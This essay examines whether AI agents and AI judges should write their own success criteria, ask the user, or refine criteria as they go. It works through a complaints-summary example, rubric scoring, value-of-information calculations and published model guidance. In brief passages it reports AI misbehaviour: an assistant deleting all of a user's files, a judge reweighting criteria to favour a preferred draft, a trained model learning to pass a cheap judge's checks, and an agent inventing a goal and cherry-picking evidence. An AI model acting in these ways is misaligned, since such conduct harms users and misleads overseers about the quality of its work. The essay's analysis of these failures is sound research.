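# Should an AI Ask What Good Looks Like Before Judging or Acting?

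## What it means to settle success criteria before a task

Success criteria are the conditions a result must meet to count as good. A company that commissions a bridge puts many of them in a contract. A person who types a request to an AI model usually states few or none, and the model has to produce something anyway. The missing criteria must then come from the model, the person, or a third party, or emerge as the work takes shape.

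The developers of these models mostly leave it to the user to set success criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe what good looks like, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that agents work best when they know what "good" looks like. This leaves open what should happen when the user hasn't described it, which is usually the case.

### The complaints summary

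A manager might ask an agent for a one-page summary of 400 customer complaints for tomorrow's board meeting, and attach the complaints without saying what the board will decide.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model picks a tool, sets its inputs and reads the result, then calls another tool, asks the user something, or finishes. In this example, the tools might open the complaint files, count and sort them, look up customer records, write a document and send an email.

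Suppose 210 of the complaints concern late deliveries, 90 concern billing, and 6 concern a battery that overheated. If the board is deciding whether to renew the courier's contract, the page should lead with deliveries and break them down by region. If it is deciding whether to recall the product, the page should focus on the six battery complaints and mention the late deliveries only briefly. If it is deciding how many support staff to hire, neither matters much, and the useful figure is how long customers waited for a reply. All three pages could be accurate, one page long and ready by morning, but only one would suit the decision the board is making.

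This request is underspecified because it leaves open something that would change what the right result is. She and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a request is underspecified whenever it and its context don't determine a single intended sequence of actions. Taken literally, that covers almost any writing task, since a good summary can be worded in many ways that would all satisfy the manager. A gap is worth worrying about only if the manager would care how it is filled.

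She and colleagues also separate underspecification from ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, as "apple" can mean the fruit or the company. Whether a request is underspecified also depends on what other information is available, so the manager's request would be clear to a colleague who had seen the board's agenda. Ambiguity in this narrow sense seems to be rarer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had a model sort 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. It labelled under 2 per cent as ambiguous, about 18 per cent as missing essential information, and 76 per cent as open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do.

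Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. When a researcher reworded a question after getting an answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last wording contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176, 45 per cent had lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, 37 per cent exact terminology, and 33 per cent preferences, such as the criteria for the answer or its format. Three people are a small sample, and reworded questions can't show how often first requests fall short in general. But the pairs do suggest what kinds of information people leave out, and explicit criteria are only part of it.

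Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. The agents' answers met noticeably less of the original need, yet their citations held up about as well as before. The agents filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, often without asking even when they recognised that something was missing. The manager would have trouble noticing this problem, because the figures on the page would still match the complaints.

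The manager also didn't say everything about what the agent may do, and a list of qualities for the finished page wouldn't cover that. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information by its role in the task. The goal covers the deliverable and what counts as finished. Context covers the inputs and circumstances, such as whether the 400 complaints are all of them or only the escalated ones. Constraints cover permissions and prohibitions, such as whether the page may name customers and whether the agent may send it to the board itself. Any of these can be vague or absent.

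Huang and colleagues ran agents on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something blurred or removed. Gaps in the goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. The design inflates both effects somewhat, because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished, and the scoring held agents to rules they hadn't been told. Even so, an agent that doesn't know a rule will often finish the job but break the rule, and the violation may not be visible in the finished file. In a cruder case from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and the assistant deletes all the files.

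*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes what a person asks for, the deeper goal behind it, and "background desiderata", which are standards the person holds but might not mention even when asked about their goals. The manager wants a page so that the board can decide. The manager surely also wants the page in the company's usual format and without a joke in the heading, but would never think to list either.

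A clarifying question is one the model asks a person to settle what an underspecified request leaves open. Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests for information or permission, made to the user or whoever controls the agent, so an agent that rechecks its own work has not asked one. Specification elicitation is broader, and means drawing out what a person wants through questions, examples or drafts. Asking a manager "What will the board decide tomorrow?" is a clarifying question. Showing the manager two half-finished pages and asking which is closer to what they want is also elicitation, and it may work on a manager who couldn't have answered the question in words.

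### The same gap in judging

Now suppose two agents have each produced a page, one leading with deliveries and the other with batteries, and an AI judge has to choose between them. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats: scoring one response on a scale, picking the better of two, or scoring a response against a reference answer. The manager's request comes with no reference answer, so only the first two are available.

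*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) expresses judging as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ takes the work $x$ and a supplied context $C$ and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. If $C$ holds only the manager's request, the inputs don't include the board's decision, and any preference between the two pages has to come from assumptions already in $J$.

Adding criteria to $C$ solves the problem only if they cover what separates the candidates, and generic criteria may not, however explicit they are. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives two example prompts. The first only tells the judge to name the better response, A or B. The second has the judge score each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, with a short justification for each. The second prompt is easier to audit, but it doesn't help the judge choose between the two pages. Both are accurate, clear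 and brief, and the prompt defines completeness as fully answering the question, which the manager never finished.

Malaviya and colleagues tested how giving judges missing context affects their evaluations. They took 1,881 queries that three models all classified as lacking context and had models write follow-up questions with plausible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up question was whether the user has high blood pressure. Human and AI judges then compared pairs of responses with and without these questions and answers. With the added context, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among AI judges and by about 3 to 5 among people. Judges also relied less on surface qualities such as style, and the ranking of some pairs of models flipped.

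The models date from 2024 and no real user supplied the context, so the exact figures are of historical interest. The flipped rankings matter more than the increased agreement, because they show that the earlier verdicts rested on a guess about who was asking. Judges who share a list of constraints will agree more often whether or not the list is the right one, and Malaviya and colleagues suspect that the AI judges were systematically checking responses against the stated constraints.

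A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge or a worker can apply. Rubrics often carry weights, so that leaving out the battery complaints could lower a page's score more than a clumsy sentence would. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires a rubric to be explicit, organised, divisible into independent parts, and checkable part by part. It also distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide the criteria. An analytic rubric scores separate dimensions, such as "coverage of safety issues, 1 to 5". An atomic rubric reduces each item to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the page give the number of overheating complaints?" A self-generated rubric is one that a model writes for its own use, whether to judge or to work.

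### Explicitness, authorship and timing

People arguing about rubrics often fail to distinguish between whether the criteria are explicit, who wrote them, and when they were settled. These vary independently, as the complaints summary shows.

| What happens | Explicit? | Author | When fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager knows what a good page would be and tells nobody | No | Manager | Before the work |
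| The manager sends a five-line rubric with the request | Yes | Manager | Before the work |
| The agent writes five lines, then drafts to them | Yes | Agent | Before the work |
| The agent drafts, the manager reacts, and they rewrite the list together | Yes | Both | During the work |
| A judge reads two finished pages, then lists what separates them | Yes | Judge | After seeing results |

Research offers examples for most of these cells. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether human experts, models or both wrote them. They describe ARCANE as an example of the mixed kind. It learns people's preferences through dialogue and turns them into a rubric that can change when the preferences do. Rubrics written by experts are expensive. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues.

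The survey's examples vary just as much in when they set the criteria. One method has the model write a rubric before it produces a response. Another fixes a rubric and then applies it to every pair of answers. Several derive criteria from finished responses by comparing those people preferred with those they rejected. Others keep adding criteria while a model is in training.

If a judge does better with a written rubric than without one, that supports making criteria explicit. It doesn't show that the judge should write the rubric, or that the rubric has to exist before the work does. Anthropic's *Outcomes*, which describes a feature for checking agents' work against a rubric, addresses timing directly, claiming that most of what people say when they review a draft is feedback they could have written down before the agent started. That may be true of a missing citation, but it is less clear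 for the researchers whom Wen and colleagues followed, who added missing details after reading an answer. The logs don't show whether they had a detail in mind and left it out or got it from the answer.

### Four answers

Faced with the manager's request, an agent or its designer has four broad options.

1. The model writes the criteria. Before drafting, it sets down what a good board summary would have to contain, and then works to that list or judges by it.
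2. The model asks the person. It finds out from the manager what the board will decide before it commits to a version, in line with Askell and colleagues, who want Claude to seek clarification where a request is genuinely ambiguous.
3. The model starts work and refines the standard later. It drafts on a reasonable guess and lets the manager's reaction correct both the page and the criteria, much as a prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has the model prepare something concrete and reviewable before it asks clarifying questions.
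4. Someone else sets the standard and checks the work. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents, a rubric goes in at the start and a separate grader, shielded from the agent's own working context, marks the result criterion by criterion and sends it back for another attempt.

Actual systems mix these options. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when its answer could change the outcome. This rule for choosing between the options requires the model to distinguish routine gaps from ones that matter.

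The four answers differ on five points. It is uncertain whether a model's judgments or work improve when it writes its own criteria, since it still lacks the information it was missing, such as the board's decision. It is also uncertain whether asking questions would recover that information, since the manager may be in meetings all day or may not have seen the agenda either. There is a dispute over whether criteria favour their author, so that an agent that tends to produce tidy tables writes a rubric that rewards them. There is another over whether written criteria narrow the task, so that the agent meets the five listed criteria but misses a sixth that any sensible colleague would have noticed. Finally, the manager, who has to answer for the page tomorrow, needs to know whether stating criteria in advance makes the agent's mistakes easier to catch or only makes the page look as though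 it has been checked.

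## The case for writing the criteria first

When the model writes its own criteria, it can start at once, and the manager doesn't have to answer questions or react to a half-finished draft. But the case for writing criteria first depends on whether they improve the judging and the work, because the convenience would matter little if they didn't.

If an AI judge gives a complaints summary 7 out of 10 without stating any criteria, the manager can't tell whether the summary lost three points for leaving out a product fault or for clumsy headings, and so can't say whether the judge was wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers and an automatic score rewards the better ones. A single number doesn't show why one answer earned more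 than another. Criteria break the number into parts that someone can check against the text.

A list of criteria also keeps the judge asking the same questions each time. Without one, a judge might mark the first page down for missing figures and not check for them in the tenth. Two judges who disagree can also use the list to find the criterion they disagree on, which is usually a smaller dispute than whether a page deserves a 7 or an 8.

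The rest of the case is that a judge can't adjust its criteria to suit a draft it likes if it fixed them before seeing any drafts. This argument comes from psychology. The best-known experiment behind it has not held up well, but a less famous one has given it some support.

### From a request to a score

The method has four steps. In the first, the model writes a set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ from the request $x$ without seeing any drafts, so that the criteria describe the task and not whichever draft came first.

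Shan and Shao describe this step in terms of probability. Before any request arrives, general principles such as helpfulness and honesty make some rubrics more plausible than others. They write this as a prior distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$. The request $x$ narrows it to $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. Many methods then take one rubric from this narrower distribution and treat it as the standard.

On this view, a self-generated rubric is one guess at what the person would care about. The complaints summary has at least three plausible clusters of rubrics, one for each decision the board might be making. A model that writes a single list has picked one cluster, perhaps without checking for others. It could write several lists and average the scores, which Shan and Shao's general formula allows, but averaging favors a page that would be tolerable for all three decisions when the manager's board is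 making only one of them.

Next the model gives each criterion a weight $w_k$, because some failures matter more than others. Users rarely specify the weights. The manager asked for one page, so the page limit belongs on the list, but the manager didn't say how heavily to penalize a page and a quarter.

The third step is to check each criterion against the draft. In the simplest version, the criterion's mark $s_k$ is 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if it doesn't. These marks are easy to add up but coarse, since a page that names four of the five main complaints gets the same zero as a page that names none. Shan and Shao list the usual alternatives. Written critiques capture more but are hard to turn into a number, and descriptions of several performance levels fall in between.

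Finally the model combines the marks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use this formula to train models on medical and scientific questions:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the criteria the draft meets, and the denominator is the total weight of all the criteria. With positive weights, a draft that meets every criterion scores 1 and a draft that meets none scores 0. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ranking of drafts judged on the same rubric, because they share a denominator. It matters only when comparing scores across requests whose rubrics differ in length or weight.

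The third step takes judgement as well as arithmetic. Somebody has to decide whether a page "names the main complaints", and AI judges get such things wrong, which limits how reliable a rubric can be. Yang and colleagues trained a model against the marks of a cheap AI judge. They had both that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, mark the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Late in training, on about 40 per cent of all the criteria, the cheap judge passed an answer that the stronger judge failed. Ordinary judging should go better, because this model had spent hundreds of training steps learning what the cheap judge would accept.

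### Two drafts and a missing criterion

Suppose the agent wrote three criteria for the complaints summary and then produced two drafts. Both drafts name the main complaints. Draft A fits on one page but gives no figures, while Draft B gives the figures but runs onto a second page.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main complaints | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives counts | 2 | 0 | 1 |
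| Fits one page | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 6 in total | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

B wins, and the manager can see why, which is the main attraction of the method. Both drafts meet the criterion with the largest weight, so it doesn't affect the order. The decision depends only on whether counts matter more than the page limit. A manager who knows that the chair of the board won't read a second page could overrule the judge in a few seconds.

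Now suppose draft B says the company is losing customers because of late deliveries, and nothing in the 400 complaints supports this. The rubric had no criterion for unsupported claims. If we add "makes no unsupported claim" with a weight of 4, only A meets the new criterion, and the weights now total 10. A scores 8/10 = 0.80 and B scores 5/10 = 0.50, so the order reverses.

A weight smaller than 4 can also reverse the ranking. If the new criterion has weight $w$, A scores $(4+w)/(6+w)$ and B scores $5/(6+w)$, so A scores higher whenever $w$ is greater than 1. A judge who thought an invented claim only slightly worse than running to a second page would still have to prefer A.

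Leaving a criterion out gives it a weight of zero. Nobody would choose zero for "makes no unsupported claim" if asked, but the model was never asked to weight it. The manager couldn't have noticed the omission from the first set of scores either, since 0.83 looks like a good mark. B led by only 5 to 4 in weight, so any omitted criterion that only A meets, and that deserves a weight above 1, was enough to overturn the result. A narrow win on a self-generated rubric therefore deserves little trust. A wide win deserves more, because overturning it would take a heavier omitted criterion, or several lighter ones that all favour the loser.

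Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues found generic criteria such as "uses clear language" and "well-organized" repeated across many of the rubrics in their training data. If the agent had added "uses clear language" with a weight of 4 and both drafts met it, A would have scored 8/10 and B 9/10. Both scores would be higher, but B would still lead and the invented claim would still be there. A criterion helps only if the drafts might differ on it, which is hard to know before seeing them.

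Even the corrected rubric leaves out what the board has to decide. If the board is meeting about a recall, a one-page document could omit any mention of a battery and still score 1.00, as long as it named the main complaints (deliveries and billing), gave accurate counts for both and made no unsupported claims.

A judge without a rubric could also have missed all of this, including the invented claim, and the manager would then have had no list to inspect. It is much easier to notice that a list of three criteria lacks a line about accuracy than to tell what a judge overlooked in giving an unexplained 7 out of 10. I think this is the best argument for written criteria, but it only holds if someone other than the model sees them.

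### A rubric the user never sees

In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short set of tips for developers, recommended writing the criteria first in a sample prompt for building applications from scratch. The prompt tells the model to think about a rubric until it is confident, consider every aspect of what makes a world-class web app, and give the rubric five to seven categories. The model then works on its solution internally and has to start again if the result isn't "hitting the top marks across all categories". The prompt describes the rubric as critical to get right and includes the instruction "do not show this to the user".

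A weighted score lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which is how draft B won despite its second page. OpenAI's rule instead requires a draft to meet every criterion. Drafts A and B would both fail on the original three criteria, and the agent would have to write a third draft with counts that fits on one page. This is probably the better rule for work the model can easily redo, and it spares the model from inventing weights. But it doesn't help when the list omits a criterion. The agent stops as soon as a draft meets everything on the list, even if the draft contains the invented claim.

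OpenAI's only stated reason for hiding the rubric is that it is for the model's own purposes. A sensible reason is that a person who asked for a web app doesn't want to scroll past seven categories of self-assessment to reach it. But the worked example depended on the manager being able to see the list and add a missing line, which hiding the rubric prevents.

The next tip on the same sheet gives another sample prompt, this one for making the model check in less often. It tells the model not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, but to proceed on the most reasonable one and document it for the user afterwards. A developer who used both prompts would get an agent that reports its assumptions but hides its standards. That is an odd division, because "the board mostly cares about volume" could be an assumption or a standard.

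Later guides don't repeat the advice to use a private rubric. The prompt structure suggested in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 has a heading for success criteria, where the developer states what must be true before the final answer. In one example, a customer service agent must decide eligibility from the available policy and account data and complete any allowed action before replying. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to keep supplying success criteria and to say when an important ambiguity should lead the model to ask a question. In both guides, the developer puts the criteria in the prompt, where the developer can read and change them.

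OpenAI doesn't say why the prompt is absent, so its absence isn't a finding against self-generated rubrics. A tip for building web apps might never have belonged in a general guide. The guides also favour shorter prompts in general. OpenAI warns GPT-5.5 users that instructions carried over from older prompts can add noise and make answers mechanical. For GPT-5.6, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in a sample of internal coding tests, while cutting the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 41 to 66 per cent. Those tests didn't isolate the effect of rubrics. Finding out whether a private rubric helps would require direct comparisons with and without one.

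### Committing before a favourite appears

Suppose the judge has read drafts A and B and prefers A, perhaps because of its layout. It can justify this preference under the original three criteria while marking each one correctly. It can admit that B has the counts and A doesn't, but give the page limit a weight of 3 instead of 1. A then wins with 6/8 = 0.75 to B's 5/8 = 0.63.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported people doing much the same in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a set of three hiring experiments. In one, participants considered applicants for police chief. Some credentials leaned towards street experience and toughness, others towards formal education and communication skills, and the experimenters varied whether a man or a woman held them. Participants treated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job, though they didn't rate the same credentials as weaker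 when a woman had them. When participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

This experiment fits the argument for rubrics unusually well. It separates changing the standard to suit a candidate from misjudging the candidate, and it shows that committing to criteria beforehand prevents the first. If the result were reliable, this would be the obvious experiment to cite.

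In 2020 Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself, reported a much larger test in *Creative destruction in science*. They combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with materials from a 2007 follow-up, and added measures to compare several explanations of hiring bias. They also asked 194 researchers to predict the results, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. The forecasters expected male evaluators to favour male candidates by 0.357 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Male evaluators actually favoured women by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference, favouring men by 0.018.

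The shift in criteria did not replicate either. Candidate gender had no overall effect on which qualities participants considered important for the job. Participants who saw themselves as highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the female candidates, the reverse of the original pattern. They may still have been fitting their criteria to a favourite, but the original theory predicted the opposite pattern, so this result doesn't support it.

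More than 15 years separated the two sets of experiments, and attitudes may have changed in that time. Tierney and colleagues found the most support for another explanation, that participants had become familiar with studies of this kind and were trying not to appear sexist. The original samples were also small, so the first results may have been wrong. The replication can't fully separate these explanations, but whichever is right, the 2005 experiments are no longer good evidence that people routinely redefine merit to suit a favoured candidate.

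The replication didn't rerun the commitment experiment, so it didn't show that commitment fails. But if the original discrimination was a fluke of small samples, its disappearance under commitment would be very little evidence that commitment works, because there would have been no bias to remove.

Better evidence comes from Ebersole's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, which tested whether people judge scientific methods by the results they produce. In its last study, parents and people who expected to become parents read about research comparing home care with day care for young children. Some of the research assigned children to groups at random, and some used statistical matching, which compares children who are similar in other respects. The two methods pointed to different conclusions. One group of participants said which method they considered more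 valid before they learned the results, and another group did so afterwards.

People who hadn't committed rejected the method whose results contradicted their existing beliefs. Among those who had, beliefs were no longer linked to judgments of the evidence, and people changed their beliefs more in response to what they read. Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance, and Tierney and colleagues reproduced the result when they reanalysed the data. Earlier studies in the dissertation, which used a hard anagram task, point the same way. People who predicted their scores beforehand were further off than people who reported a prediction afterwards, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more.

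The reanalysis also looked at parents who believed home care was better but used day care or planned to, and so had reason to hope they were wrong. An earlier experiment had found that such people judged the evidence in line with their hopes. In this larger sample they judged it in line with their beliefs, so there was no wishful thinking for commitment to correct. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the hiring experiments suggested. Committing to a standard can stop people from judging evidence by whether it fits what they already believe, but whether it also stops them from favouring what they want remains open.

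All of these participants were people, so the argument for AI judges is partly an analogy. The way language models work also gives it some direct support. A language model produces each word based on the words before it. If it names a winner before listing criteria, the winner is already part of the text it bases the criteria on. Writing the criteria first removes that particular influence.

The analogy also shows that committing to criteria in advance works only when the judge doesn't know which result the criteria will favor. Ebersole's participants didn't know which conclusion their preferred method would support, just as the hiring participants didn't know which applicant their criteria would help. An AI judge is in a similar position when it writes a rubric before opening two strangers' drafts. But an agent that writes a rubric for its own next draft may just list what it was going to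 do anyway, because the rubric and the draft come from the same habits. The judge also has to stick to its criteria. If it can change the weights after opening the drafts, or decide that "one page" allows for an appendix, the earlier list constrains it very little.

A commitment that does bind has a drawback, as the worked example shows. Tierney and colleagues point out that judging new evidence in the light of prior beliefs is arguably rational, since a surprising result is some reason to doubt the method behind it. Drafts can be informative in the same way, and people often work out what they want by looking at results. A judge who reads B, finds the invented claim and adds a criterion against it has learned something about the task, while a judge who triples the weight of the page limit to rescue A has not. A strict rule against changing the rubric after seeing the drafts would stop them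 both.

A workable compromise is to let the judge change its criteria but keep the original version. The judge reports that B led by 0.83 to 0.67 on the criteria it wrote beforehand. It then reports that it found a claim in B that the complaints don't support, and that A leads by 0.80 to 0.50 once a criterion for this is added. The manager can check the claim and decide whether the new criterion deserves a weight of 4. If the rubric stays private, the manager learns only that the judge chose A.

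## The case for asking the person first

A rubric for the complaints summary can be clear, sensibly weighted and fixed before any draft exists, but still be wrong for the board's meeting. Nothing in the 400 complaints shows whether the board is voting on the courier's contract or on a recall, so the model can't find out by rereading them or thinking longer, but the manager could tell it in four words.

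Another reason to ask is that the manager should decide whether a short page matters more than a complete one. A model that guesses can at best match the manager's standard, and if it guesses wrong, it substitutes its own.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes similar points, although it defends written rules for models rather than the practice of asking users. An assistant sees only the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the result. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but it doesn't determine how to trade off values against each other. OpenAI also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently. A better model would write a better page for either vote and might guess the coming vote more accurately, but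 it would still be guessing if nothing it could read mentioned the vote.

This argument applies only to facts that the model can't get elsewhere. If the board's agenda is attached to an entry in the manager's calendar, an agent that can open the calendar doesn't need to ask for it. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to try context and trusted sources first, and to ask the user only if it is still uncertain.

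### What an answer is worth

Questions have a cost. The manager has to stop, read and reply, and the agent may sit idle in the meantime. Decision theory offers a way to compare that cost with the benefit. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

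Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is an answer the person might give, $a$ is an action the agent could take, and $U(a)$ is how good the result would be for the person. To compute the first term, the agent finds the best action for each possible answer and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the value of the best action given what the agent already knows. The agent should ask if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

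Suppose the agent thinks the board is voting on the courier's contract with probability 0.6 and on a recall with probability 0.4. The right page is worth 1, and the wrong page is worth 0.2 because its figures are accurate and the manager can reuse some of them. If the agent acts now, it should write the courier page, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it first gets a reliable answer, it will write the right page, so the answer is worth 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. If interrupting the manager takes away 0.1 on the same scale, asking still gains 0.22, so the agent should ask.

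Now suppose the agent has read an email about negotiations with the courier and is 95 per cent confident. Acting now is worth 0.96, so an answer would add only 0.04. Interrupting the person subtracts 0.1, so the agent should get on with the page. It should ask only if its confidence is below 87.5 per cent.

The result changes if the agent will email the page straight to the board. Suppose sending the right page is worth 1, sending the wrong page is worth −10, and sending nothing is worth 0. If the courier page has a 0.6 chance of being right, sending it has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so without an answer the agent should send nothing. With a reliable answer it can send the right page, so the answer is worth 1. The possible loss of 10 doesn't raise this figure, because a careful agent wouldn't have taken the risk. For a reckless agent that would have sent the courier page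 anyway, asking would be worth 4.4.

| Where the page goes | Confidence in the courier reading | Best action without asking | Value of that action | Value of a reliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the manager | 0.60 | Write the courier page | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| To the manager | 0.95 | Write the courier page | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Straight to the board | 0.60 | Send nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Straight to the board | 0.95 | Send the courier page | 0.45 | 0.55 |

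At 95 per cent confidence, the answer is worth almost 14 times as much when the page goes straight to the board. An agent told to ask whenever its confidence falls below 90 per cent wouldn't ask in either case, though it should in the second. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such thresholds, which someone has to tune for each task, with a calculation of this kind. In tests on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives throughout, by up to 1.36 points of utility in high-cost settings. The size of that gain depends on how outcomes were scored, but performing this well without tuning is useful in itself, because an agent that handles varied requests can't have a threshold tuned for each one.

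*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a similar formula but subtracts the burden of asking the question. It adds that an answer has no positive value as information if it leaves the agent's beliefs, its authorisation and the value of its later actions unchanged. The answer to "Would you like the page to be accurate?" would change none of these. But "May I send this to the board?" can be worth asking even when the agent is almost sure of the answer, because it may not be authorised to send it until the manager says yes.

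The value of a question also depends on what else the agent could do. It might write both pages and let the manager choose. If that is worth 0.9 under either reading, because choosing takes the manager a minute, asking first adds only 0.1.

### When answers are unreliable

The manager may not have seen the agenda, or may misread the question. Suppose the page goes to the manager, whose answer is right with probability $r$ whichever vote is coming. An agent that follows the answer writes the right page with probability $r$, so at the original odds the answer is worth $0.8(r - 0.6)$ when $r$ is at least 0.6. At $r = 0.8$ this is 0.16, half the value of a perfect answer. At $r = 0.6$ it is zero, because the manager's answer is no more likely to be right than the agent's own guess.

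If the manager says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise answers correctly, the question is again worth 0.16. But unlike an agent that has been given a wrong answer, this agent can tell when it is still guessing and can mark the page to show that.

Unreliable answers lose their value faster when the page goes straight to the board. Suppose the manager is right 80 per cent of the time and says "the courier contract". The agent's confidence in that reading rises from 60 to about 86 per cent, but sending the page is worthwhile only above about 91 per cent. The agent would still send nothing, so the question is worth nothing. It would be worth 0.45 if the manager were right 95 per cent of the time, and 1 if the manager were always right. Before an irreversible step, the agent therefore needs a question that is hard to answer wrongly. It could show the manager the finished page with the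 list of recipients and ask whether to send it.

The formula can also lead to absurd decisions. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure of the courier reading and the manager is right 90 per cent of the time. If the manager says the vote is about a recall, under the formula the agent would still put only 32 per cent on a recall and write the courier page, which would infuriate the manager. The calculation treats the manager as an imperfect source of information about a hidden fact. That is reasonable for an agenda but much less so for the manager's own preferences, since a page and a quarter is fine if the manager says it is. Even for the agenda, the agent would do better to mention the conflicting email and ask again.

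Asking too many trivial questions may make people's answers to later, important ones less reliable. OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. A manager who has clicked "yes" nine times is likely to read the tenth request less carefully, even if it is about emailing the board.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

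The Model Spec's guidance on clarification is close to the value-of-information rule without the numbers. OpenAI wants the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. It suggests replacing trivial questions with stated assumptions that the user can correct, and in most cases it prefers that the assistant attempt the task rather than stop. This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it in the December 2025 or August 2026 updates, although both included small edits that the notes don't describe.

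The examples in the Spec show when an assistant should ask before answering. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester, because the user is much more likely to mean New York and can correct a wrong guess with one more message. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because it has no good first guess and a generic card would hardly help. When a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name shared by several teams, the assistant should ask which team they mean unless it remembers which one they support.

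In another example, a developer asks for code to be translated into JavaScript and says to output only the code. The Spec counts a question about where the code will run as a violation. The output may go straight to a program, and a question would then break the program without reaching anyone who could answer.

The Spec treats the deleted desktop files as a case of misunderstanding the task. It says the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those where appropriate. In a related example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The preferred reply offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving does less harm if it turns out to be wrong, so the assistant has less need to ask.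 If the right action gained 1 and the wrong action lost 0.5 instead of 10, acting with a 0.6 chance of being right would be worth 0.4, and a reliable answer would be worth 0.6 instead of 1.

OpenAI's Model Spec treats its general advice on clarifying questions as a guideline, which users and developers can override even implicitly. Its rules on side effects and on staying within an agreed scope are at the root level, which neither can override. An agreed scope covers the tasks the assistant may pursue, the time and money it may spend, and the points at which it must stop for approval. In the Spec's example of a business trip to London, the assistant states its assumptions about flights and hotel, a budget of 4,000 dollars and a deadline of 24 hours, then asks for one confirmation before booking anything. Confirming all the assumptions at once takes less of the user's time than answering a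 separate question about each, as long as the user reads them all.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to clarify genuine ambiguity and warns it against assuming more than is reasonable about what the user "really" wants. This warning limits the constitution's own instruction to look for the goal behind a request. Claude can infer that the manager wants a page the board can use. But if it decides that the manager "really" wants to get rid of the courier, and selects complaints to support that, it has invented a goal. Asking first would let the manager reject that idea before it affected the page.

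### Prompting a model to notice what is missing

To apply the value-of-information rule, an agent needs to know how unsure it is about the request. Many agents report a single confidence score, which combines different sources of uncertainty. An agent might report low confidence because sorting 400 complaints is difficult, or because it doesn't know what the board will decide. The manager's answer would help only with the second problem.

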